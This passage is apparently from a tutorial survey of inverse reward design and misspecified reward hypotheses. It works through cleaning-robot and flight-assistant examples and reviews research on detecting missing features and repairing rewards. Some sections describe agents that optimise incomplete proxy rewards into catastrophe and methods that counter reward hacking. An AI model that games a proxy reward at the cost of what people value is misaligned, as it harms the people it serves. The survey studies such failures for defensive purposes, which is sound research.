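In each experiment, a simulated designer answered 20 questions about a single training environment. The robot then planned with its mean reward in 100 new environments, and the researchers measured its regret. After the first answer, ordinary inverse reward design, where the designer chooses from all the proxies at once, had lower regret than small queries. But even randomly chosen small queries had lower regret after as few as five answers, and actively chosen ones did better still. Asking the designer to choose from all the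 proxies again mostly confirmed which behaviour was best, while small sets forced the designer to compare inferior ones.

### Linear questions about a quadratic reward

In a further test, the true reward was quadratic, so it also depended on products of features. With 20 features, this added 210 weights (190 for pairs and 20 for squares). The designer could still choose only linear proxies. When the robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear too, it became confident in its estimate (its posterior had low entropy), but its regret in new environments was high, as the theory of misspecified posteriors would predict.

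When the robot's hypothesis space instead included quadratic rewards, feature queries about linear proxies worked well and outperformed both random feature queries and repeated full inverse reward design. The proxies could be simpler than the true reward because the inference uses only the behaviour each proxy produces. A linear proxy can send the robot to a state where two features interact, and the designer's judgement of that behaviour gives information about the interaction.

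A quadratic reward is still linear in a larger set of features, with one for every product. In the cleaning example, adding the product of the two yes-or-no features makes it possible to write the true reward exactly:

bleach + ammonia − 3 × (bleach × ammonia)

If training never combines the products, the new feature is always zero and its weight depends entirely on the prior. If that prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the evidence has fixed the other two weights at 1, the robot still expects a reward of 2 for using both products but now assigns a 34% chance to the reward being negative. A cautious planner can respond to that uncertainty, which is absent from the two-weight version. A query could go further by offering Alice a proxy that makes the robot combine the products in simulation.

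The test favoured the method in some respects. The robot's wider hypothesis space had the correct form because the true reward was quadratic. A reward with interactions among three features would still have been outside it. The designer was simulated, with no people taking part, and its accuracy was 0.5, the same value the robot assumed. *Active Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that queries can't reveal the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, so lava would remain a problem.

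### Missing features and surplus features

A missing feature can be worse than a missing interaction because the robot may attribute its effect to another feature. Suppose Alice's flight assistant has a feature for price but none for red-eyes. In training, she repeatedly chooses between a $6 red-eye and an $8 daytime flight that are otherwise alike. The red-eye is worth −9 to her and the daytime flight −8, so with a beta of 1 she picks the daytime flight 73% of the time. The assistant can fit these choices exactly with a weight of +0.5 on each dollar of price. If it then uses that weight to choose among daytime flights costing between $5 and $12, it books the most expensive one.

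More training choices of the same kind would only make the assistant more certain of the inferred reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero because the inferred reward exactly predicts how often she makes each choice. A perfect fit to the training evidence therefore doesn't rule out a misspecified hypothesis space.

A surplus feature usually does less damage than a missing one. If the assistant also records the colour of the aircraft, the true reward is still in its hypothesis space, with a weight of zero on colour. The assistant needs more evidence to learn that weight, and can't learn it if all the training aircraft are white, but evidence from varied flights can correct the error. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines missing and surplus features for a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and may disobey them. In that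 setting, a wrong set of features affects both which reward the robot learns and when it disobeys.

### How optimisation sacrifices what the reward omits

The flight assistant misjudges a feature that it can see, but an agent can also do harm by using up something that its reward leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who values several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and an AI whose reward covers only some of those attributes. The paper gives conditions under which optimising the incomplete reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

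Suppose 100 units of a resource produce two things that Alice values. If x units go to the first and y to the second, the true reward is √x + √y. The agent's reward includes only √x.

| Units for the first | Units for the second | Agent's reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the agent starts in the first row, its early improvements also help Alice, and the harm comes from continuing past the second row. The loss is limited here because √y can't fall below zero. If the true reward were the sum of the logarithms instead, it would fall without limit as y approached zero. The bound of 2eH would then give no protection, since no finite e would cover every possible state.

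Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that it is unclear whether the scenarios in earlier work of this kind are easy to avoid. They study an agent that knows its environment well and optimises a fixed reward on outcomes. Under their conditions, it causes a catastrophe unless the designer has provided an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Random or simple behaviour is safe by comparison. In their example, a humanoid robot that acts at random falls over, but a superintelligent one that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can prevent the catastrophe and produce valuable outcomes, much as stopping at the second row of the table would be best.

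Marklund and colleagues measure the designer's information in bits. A proxy with 20 weights that can each take ten values contains at most 66 bits. If Alice's list of proxies leads to only two behaviours, her choice provides at most one bit about the true reward. Inverse reward design doesn't commit to the proxy as written, so the catastrophe result doesn't apply to it directly. The result becomes more relevant once the robot is certain of an inferred reward and optimises only that, because the inferred reward is then also a fixed approximation.

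### A wrong model of the designer is a different error

In the examples so far, the robot has had the right model of how Alice chooses proxies but the wrong set of possible rewards. Theorists more often study the opposite error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider a learner that has the wrong rule for how a person's reward produces her behaviour. The learner returns a reward that would have produced the observed behaviour under that rule. They allow any hypothesis space, including a restricted one, but assume it contains the true reward.

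One way to compare rewards is by a distance between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) only classified two rewards as equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

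Even a tiny error in the behavioural model can make it impossible to guarantee that this distance is below 0.5. This happens if the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, or if the discount factor, which sets how much less a person values later rewards, is. For example, suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a state and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth −900 at the time of entry, so the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty is worth −910, so each visit has a net value of −10. Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 changes this to −10,000. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't tell any of these reward functions apart.

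A small change in behaviour can also reverse which option the inferred reward ranks higher. A person with a beta of 1 uses bleach 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than doing nothing, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because a reward can consist mostly of large amounts that don't affect behaviour.

If a person picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, a learner that sees the complete policy can assume any wrong value of beta and still recover the correct order of policies, because the error rescales the whole reward. This doesn't contradict the earlier warnings about beta, which apply when the learner sees only a single proxy. In that case, a wrong beta rescales only the weights that the proxy gives evidence about.

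### Restricting rewards can help and hurt

In an appendix, Skalse and Abate give several reasons to restrict the set of rewards. Researchers may want to consider only rewards that depend on the state, or they may know that certain features don't matter. Restricting the set can also exclude contrived counterexamples. Their definition of robustness is worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards violates it even if the learner would do well with almost all the others. If the true reward lies in some smaller set with at least 95% probability, and the learner always chooses from that set when it can, a guarantee for that set holds with at least the same probability.

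Linear rewards on terrain features are such a restriction. They rule out the rewards of 900 and 1,000 above, because they give every grass cell the same reward however the robot enters or leaves it. A robot limited to them is therefore less exposed to errors in its discount factor. Skalse and Abate suggest that restrictions might avoid some of their negative results, but caution that this isn't straightforward, partly because someone must ensure that the true reward is still in the set. The restriction protects the robot against a wrong model of Alice, but it also causes the cleaning and flight failures when her reward is outside the set.

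Their distance also helps explain when a reward outside the set is close enough. If the robot prefers one policy to another under the inferred reward, the true reward lost by following that preference is at most a constant times the distance times the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. A small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. By the bound of 2eH, a small e is also sufficient, but it is not necessary, because doubling a reward can make e very large without changing the order of any policies. Both measures, however, need to be small in the environment where the robot will act, and the distance depends on that environment's transitions.

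Improving the model of the designer won't add the true reward to the hypothesis space. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes attempts to account for how people discount the future and respond to risk. These could correct a robot that misreads Alice's impatience, but they would not give a flight assistant a feature for red-eye flights.

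It can be hard to distinguish the two errors using the evidence. Suppose the flight assistant assumes that Alice dislikes paying, so it fixes the price weight at −1 and estimates her beta instead. She keeps choosing the $8 flight over the $6 one, which looks like a mistake under that price weight, so the best-fitting beta is zero. The assistant concludes that she chooses at random, although her true beta is 1. If it had fixed beta at 1 and estimated the price weight, it would have concluded that she likes expensive flights. Neither version can represent her actual reason for avoiding the $6 flight, which is that it leaves at night.

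## Detecting a missing reward and widening the hypotheses

The flight assistant could become certain that Alice likes high prices because each hypothesis's posterior probability depends only on how it compares with the other hypotheses. Even if all of them are bad, the best one can end up with nearly all the probability.

After 100 proxies spread evenly over rooms with bleach, ammonia or both, the cleaning robot was almost certain that both weights were 0. The true reward would typically have made the same 100 choices about 66,000 times more probable than those weights did. The robot never makes that comparison, because the true reward isn't among its hypotheses. To notice the problem, it needs to check how well its best hypothesis fits the choices in absolute terms.

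### How accurate the person appears to be

Bobu's *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* gives a simple test. If a person seems suboptimal under every hypothesis, the hypothesis space is probably wrong. To apply the test, the robot infers beta together with the weights instead of treating beta as known. Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling beta, so the robot considers only weight vectors of length 1. It then finds the best-fitting beta for each vector. If even the highest of these betas is low, no hypothesis explains the person's choices well.

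The table applies this test to the cleaning robot, given many rooms. Alice's true beta is 1 in every row. If her reward were linear, with 1 for each product and 2 for both, her apparent accuracy would be 1.41, because that is the length of the weight vector (1, 1).

| Share of rooms offering both | Best weights of length 1 | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 on each | 1.41 |
| 10% | 0.71 on each | 0.73 |
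| 33% | all equally good | 0 |
| 60% | −0.71 on each | 0.38 |

The test works best when a third of the rooms offer both products, since Alice then seems to choose at random under every linear reward. When no room offers both, she looks exactly as accurate as a designer with a linear reward, and the robot would combine the products in a new building. If 10% of the rooms offer both, the robot would still combine them, and it would notice Alice's lower accuracy only if it knew how accurate she usually is.

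*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) developed this approach for cases where people push a robot to correct its path. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended it to full demonstrations. In the demonstrations, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses used three features: the efficiency of the motion, the distance from the table and the closeness to the laptop. The robot considered 19 sets of weights on these features and nine values of beta between 0.01 and 100.

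When the task was to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights and a high beta from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, all the weights were about equally likely and the lowest betas fitted best. A low beta also limits how far such demonstrations can mislead the robot, because every set of weights then predicts nearly the same behaviour and the posterior stays close to the prior.

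### Misses and false alarms

The test can fail to detect a missing feature when a listed one happens to vary with it. When people started from a different position, some of the demonstrations that kept the cup away from the body also kept it away from the laptop. From these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people moved the cup without regard to the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot was less confident than when people really were avoiding the laptop, though the laptop weights still fitted slightly better than the rest.

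False alarms can also occur when the robot has the right feature. In another task, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The feature added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and then stayed just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. A single such demonstration looked like poor optimisation, although all 12 demonstrations together led to the correct weights with a reasonably high beta.

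Careless demonstrations also lower the best-fitting beta. In the laptop task, one good demonstration gave a beta of about 100, but all 12 together gave about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong model of the person.

Repeating a question can separate carelessness from a consistent preference. When a third of the cleaning robot's rooms have both products, its best hypothesis is that Alice chooses at random. A person choosing at random would use bleach in about 50 of 100 rooms that have only bleach, give or take 5. Alice would use it in about 73, and she would use both products in about 27 of 100 rooms that have both. Careless errors vary from one occasion to the next, while the effects of a missing feature recur in the same kind of situation. Some human biases recur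 too, so the robot can infer from a repeated discrepancy that its model is wrong, but not which part of the model is wrong.

### Corrections during a task

Inferring the weights and beta together takes too long when someone is pushing on a moving robot. The 2018 method therefore estimates beta from the effort of the push:

β̂ = k / (2 (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, expressed as forces on the robot's joints, and k is the number of components in u. u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. If k is 7 and u has a squared size of 10, the estimate is 3.5 when u\* has a squared size of 9, and 0.44 when u\* has a squared size of 2. The lower estimate suggests that the person was trying to change something other than the known features.

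For example, someone who pushes the arm away from her body may also move it slightly towards the table. A robot that knows only about the table would ordinarily conclude that she wants the cup lower. But a straight downward push would have lowered it with much less effort, so the estimated beta is low.

To decide what counts as low, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people whose aims they knew. They fitted one distribution of β̂ to pushes aimed at features the robot had, and another to pushes aimed at features it lacked. During a task, the robot uses these distributions to estimate the probability p that its features explain a push, and then updates its weights:

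new weights = old weights − α p × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The minus sign appears because these weights measure cost, and α sets the step size. If p is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

The user study in the 2020 paper had 12 participants and four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the faulty path and the desired one. They then corrected the robot under two learning methods, one with a fixed beta and one that estimated beta, without knowing how either method worked.

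Estimating beta led to significantly lower regret when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), but made no detectable difference when the robot had it (p = 0.9991). Regret here is the gap between the features of the desired path and those of the actual one. Participants reported significantly less unintended learning with the estimated beta, but no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a push stops the robot from learning something wrong from it but doesn't give the robot the missing feature.

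A clumsy push can still cause a false alarm. If someone wants the cup lower but pushes mostly sideways, the estimate is low and the robot discards a correction it could have used. The method also needs calibration with pushes whose purpose is known, and Bobu and colleagues could not automate this calibration.

### Why a single linear proxy passes the test

These experiments used demonstrations and pushes, but inverse reward design usually starts with one proxy. If that proxy is a weighted sum of the robot's own features, it can't fail the test. A robot that plans well with the proxy behaves as well as possible under the proxy's weights, so Alice looks perfectly accurate under at least one hypothesis, whatever her true reward is.

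Proxies for several environments can contradict one another. Suppose Alice is perfectly accurate and writes one proxy for each kind of room. Her proxy for the bleach room makes the robot use bleach, so the weight on bleach can't be negative. Likewise, her proxy for the ammonia room shows that the weight on ammonia can't be negative. In the room with both, the robot does nothing, so the two weights can't add up to more than zero. All three conditions hold only if both weights are zero, but zero weights can't explain why Alice reliably prefers one option.

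If her accuracy is only 1, the same three choices are weak evidence. They have a probability of 39% under the true reward and 12.5% under the best linear one, a ratio of about three. Distinguishing a missing interaction from a few mistakes would take many more proxies.

### Checking predictions in new environments

We can also test the robot on environments left out of the inference. If Alice writes proxies for ten maps, the robot can infer the weights from eight of them and predict the behaviour her proxies produce on the other two. To judge whether a poor fit matters, we can draw weights from the posterior, simulate designers with those weights on the two maps, and count how often their choices fit the predictions as badly as Alice's do. If this almost never happens, some part of the model is wrong.

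Testing on randomly chosen held-out maps may miss the problem. If the cleaning robot learns only from rooms with a single product, it will also predict Alice's choices correctly in other such rooms. In rooms that offer both products, it predicts that she will use both 88% of the time, but she does so only 27% of the time. The robot assigns a probability of only 0.17% to her not using both in three of these rooms in a row. A designer should therefore hold out whole kinds of situations, especially combinations of features that also occur separately.

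Bobu and colleagues make the related point that the more varied the data used for inference are, the less likely it is that one wrong hypothesis explains them all. Still, a robot that has passed the test on every lava-free map could be wrong about lava, because the test can only cover situations that somebody thought to include.

### Poorly covered features and absent features

A wrong prediction may mean that the robot needs more evidence about a feature it already has, or that it lacks a feature it needs. In the original Lavaland experiment with terrain indicators, the robot had a feature for lava, but none of its training maps contained any. Its uncertainty about the lava weight was justified, and a map with lava could have reduced that uncertainty. The flight assistant had no feature for red-eye flights, so it had no weight for them to be uncertain about.

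To tell the two apart, the designer can look for any weights that explain both the training choices and the held-out ones. If such weights exist but the posterior gave them little probability, the problem may be too little evidence or a bad prior. If no such weights exist, changing the prior over weights won't help. For the cleaning robot, no pair of positive weights can explain why Alice avoids using both products.

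Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to find features that demonstrations cover poorly. They assume a person who attends to a feature keeps it fairly steady across demonstrations. If the distance to a laptop varies a lot, she may not care about it, or she may have neglected it while concentrating on keeping a cup upright. To learn how much variation is normal, the robot simulates people who do and don't optimise each feature. It then works out which set of neglected features best explains the variation in the demonstrations, tells the person which features it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations.

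The method gives each feature its own beta. A neglected feature gets a low beta in the first demonstrations and a high one in the new demonstrations, so the robot doesn't infer that the person is indifferent to a feature they only neglected. In simulation, the method generally recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues compared three ways of asking for more demonstrations. The table shows the average change in true reward, on a normalised scale, after the robot learned from the new demonstrations.

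| Before the new demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| no guidance | −0.018 |
| the robot showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| the robot named the feature | +0.021 |

The separate betas explain much of this gain. Without them, the demonstrations given after an explanation changed the reward by −0.017. With the same betas in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Explanations didn't significantly reduce the participants' workload either, and five people preferred the explanation while five preferred watching the robot's behaviour. The explanation always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

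Variation is also poor evidence of whether Alice cares about a feature that never changes in training. On lava-free maps, the lava count is always zero whether or not Alice cares about lava. If the robot compares her count with those of simulated people on maps that contain lava, it could wrongly conclude that she carefully avoided lava.

*Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same diagnosis but asks people to compare two trajectories instead of giving more demonstrations. Its prior keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-covered features, is flat for poorly covered ones, and pulls the weights of apparently irrelevant features towards zero. The robot then asks for the comparisons it expects to be most informative and tells the person which features to consider. When the robot asked few questions, the new prior did up to 30.8% better in simulation than a standard method that starts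 from the original posterior. In a user study, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved reward recovery.

The inference assumes that people follow these instructions. Suppose the robot asks someone to consider only the distance from people, and she picks the trajectory that passes closer to a person because it stays much farther from a laptop. The robot would attribute her choice entirely to the distance from people and learn that passing closer to them is better.

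Both 2026 methods deal with poorly covered features, but they start from a list of candidate features and can't discover one that isn't on it. Both also use a language model to judge which candidates are relevant, so a wrong judgement can exclude a listed feature or push its weight towards zero.

### Adding a missing feature

If Alice knows what is missing, she may be able to teach it directly by moving the robot arm, as in the feature-learning method of Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues described earlier. She has to recognise the feature and be able to show it getting weaker, which is easy for closeness to her body but awkward for a yes-or-no feature such as whether a flight is a red-eye. The robot's sensors must also record the relevant information. The robot could ask for such lessons only when Alice appears inaccurate under every existing hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues suggest using this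 sign to trigger a switch to a richer hypothesis space, which they note would need more data and computation.

A language model can instead suggest features that Alice hasn't thought of. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, which of those things can be measured from the available observations, and how to compute them. They produce a small set of features written as code, each with a guessed range for its total over a trajectory.

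The second stage learns the weights from preferences between imagined trajectories. Each imagined trajectory is a list of feature totals drawn at random from the guessed ranges, so nobody has to train or run an agent to produce it. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which may make them easier to compare.

If the method assumes that preferences contain no errors, it looks for pairs that the remaining weights rank differently. Suppose the flight assistant now has a red-eye feature with a weight between −9 and −1, and the price weight is −1. The reward of a $6 red-eye minus that of an $8 daytime flight could be anywhere from −7 to 1, so Alice's answer would narrow the range of the red-eye weight. If the daytime flight cost $20, the difference would be between 5 and 13, so every remaining weight would favor the red-eye and asking her would be pointless.

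Imagined trajectories can also separate features that always occur together in training, for example by comparing two flights with the same price, only one of which is a red-eye. But if Alice sees only that an imagined trajectory contains ten uses of bleach and ten of ammonia, she can't tell whether the robot combined them in the same rooms. Her answers can't reveal that she objects to combining them unless the language models also propose a feature for combining products.

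Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving. Its rewards were closer to the true ones than those a language model wrote when prompted directly, and it matched or outperformed methods that collect preferences over real trajectories. They measured closeness by how similarly the learned and true rewards ranked 500 trajectories. The directly prompted language model often did no better with a very detailed description of the true reward than with no description.

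All the preferences in these tests came from a known reward function or a language model. The tests therefore don't show whether people can reliably compare lists of feature totals, some of which may describe impossible trajectories.

### Repairing a reward without naming what is missing

Sometimes Alice can recognise bad behaviour without being able to explain it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method for this situation, called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the proxy and learns a correction g, so that

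repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The method first trains an agent on the proxy. A person then compares the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as a simple rule or an older system. The method fits g to the person's preferences, retrains the agent on the repaired reward, and repeats the process.

Many corrections could explain the same preferences, so the method favours those that change the proxy only where it errs. If the proxy ranks a pair of trajectories correctly, the method penalises corrections to either one. If the ranking is wrong, the method penalises corrections only to the preferred trajectory, which encourages lowering the reward of the other. This suits proxies that give too much reward to bad behaviour, and the penalties weaken over time in case that assumption is wrong.

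On Alice's lava map, such a repair fixes the behaviour she saw without recovering her reward. Her proxy gives 9 to the shortcut with three lava cells and 4 to the dirt route. If she prefers the dirt route, the correction has to take more than 5 off the shortcut, or about 1.7 per lava cell. With a correction of −2 per cell, the shortcut earns 3 and the robot stays on the dirt. But the true lava weight is −50, so the robot would still wrongly cross one lava cell to avoid a detour of twenty dirt cells. Fixing that mistake would take another comparison.

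Because g is a neural network that can depend on each state, action and next state, the repaired reward need not be linear. The cleaning robot's proxy needs a correction of −3 only when the robot uses both products. Repairing one case could take much less evidence than learning the whole reward from scratch.

On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a reward entirely from preferences, and needed substantially fewer comparisons, though the preferences were simulated. The method requires a reference policy and repeated training. Somebody also has to see the bad behaviour before anyone can correct it, so if that behaviour is dangerous, as with entering lava, it should happen in a simulator.

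When two sources of evidence disagree, it may be better to keep several rewards under consideration than to choose one repair. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers an assistant that has inferred one reward from what Alice says and another from what she does. Ordinary Bayesian inference multiplies the two likelihoods, which can produce a confident answer that neither source supports. For example, suppose the two sources give normal distributions for a weight, centred at −1 and −9, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the combined estimate is −5 with a standard deviation of only 0.71, although −5 is four standard deviations from the mean of each source's distribution.

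Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead want a broad distribution that includes the rewards between the two. In one of their examples, Alice says she wants a short flight, but her past choices suggest she wants a cheap one. The reward based on her statement has weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and the reward based on her choices has weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

| Flight | First reward | Second reward | Equal weights of −1 |
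|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −10 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −7 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −8 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −10 |

If each weight can come from either source, the two weights can also be equal, which makes the $2 flight the best. The $6 flight is best only if an hour is worth between $1.33 and $3, so the distribution also has to include intermediate trade-offs. The assistant would then have a reason to ask Alice before booking.

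They also want the distribution to give similar probability to the behaviours favoured by the two sources, and to stay informative where the sources agree. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for rewards compatible with behaviours between those the two original rewards produce. In a small simulated environment, it balanced caution and usefulness well, and a variant gave more protection against errors in the original rewards.

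The drawback is that the robot remains uncertain and may have to ask more questions or avoid irreversible actions. If both sources are wrong in the same way, their agreement can make it confident in bad behaviour. The method also doesn't add features, so it can't help if both sources leave out red-eyes.

### Why not start with a much richer hypothesis space?

Allowing any reward from the beginning would be an extreme case of the earlier trade-off between expressing more rewards and identifying the right one. With 20 yes-or-no features, a completely general reward needs a separate value for each of 1,048,576 combinations, while a linear one needs 20 weights and a constant. Most combinations would never occur in training, so their rewards would depend on the prior.

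A richer space also makes missing features harder to detect. Suppose the flight assistant has 20 weights and Alice answers 40 questions, each between two flights, by tossing a coin. A standard counting argument shows that, if the flights have no special structure, there is a 50% chance that some set of weights fits all her answers. If the assistant also has a weight for the square of each feature and the product of each pair, it has 230 weights, and the chance is still 50% after 460 questions. Bobu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with demonstrations, because an expressive hypothesis space may always contain some reward that explains a single demonstration.

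The earlier experiment with quadratic rewards shows that a richer hypothesis space can help when it includes the true reward and the designer answers well-chosen questions. The practical choice is to widen the space where a test has failed and collect evidence about the new weights at the same time.

### What to do after a failed test

1. Ask Alice to repeat some of the choices that the robot predicted badly. If her answers vary at random, estimate her accuracy again before changing the features.
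2. If she repeats the same choices, check the rest of the model. Make sure that the planner finds good routes, that the list of possible proxies is realistic and that she understood what she saw.
3. Look for weights that explain both the training choices and the failed predictions. If they exist, keep the features, reconsider the prior and collect evidence on maps where the uncertain features vary separately.
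4. If no weights work, put the failures side by side and ask Alice what they have in common. Try combinations of existing features first, since these need no new sensors.
5. If she can name something new, write it as a feature or teach it by demonstration. If she can't, ask a language model for candidates. If she can only say which behaviour is better, repair the proxy from her preferences.
6. Give any new weight a prior that allows large values of either sign, unless there is a good reason to exclude them. Then find or simulate situations in which the new feature changes while the old ones stay the same.
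7. Test the result on environments that played no part in the repair. The ones that exposed the problem are now training data.
8. Until the robot passes, keep it to behaviour that people have already checked, and have it stop and ask before doing anything irreversible.
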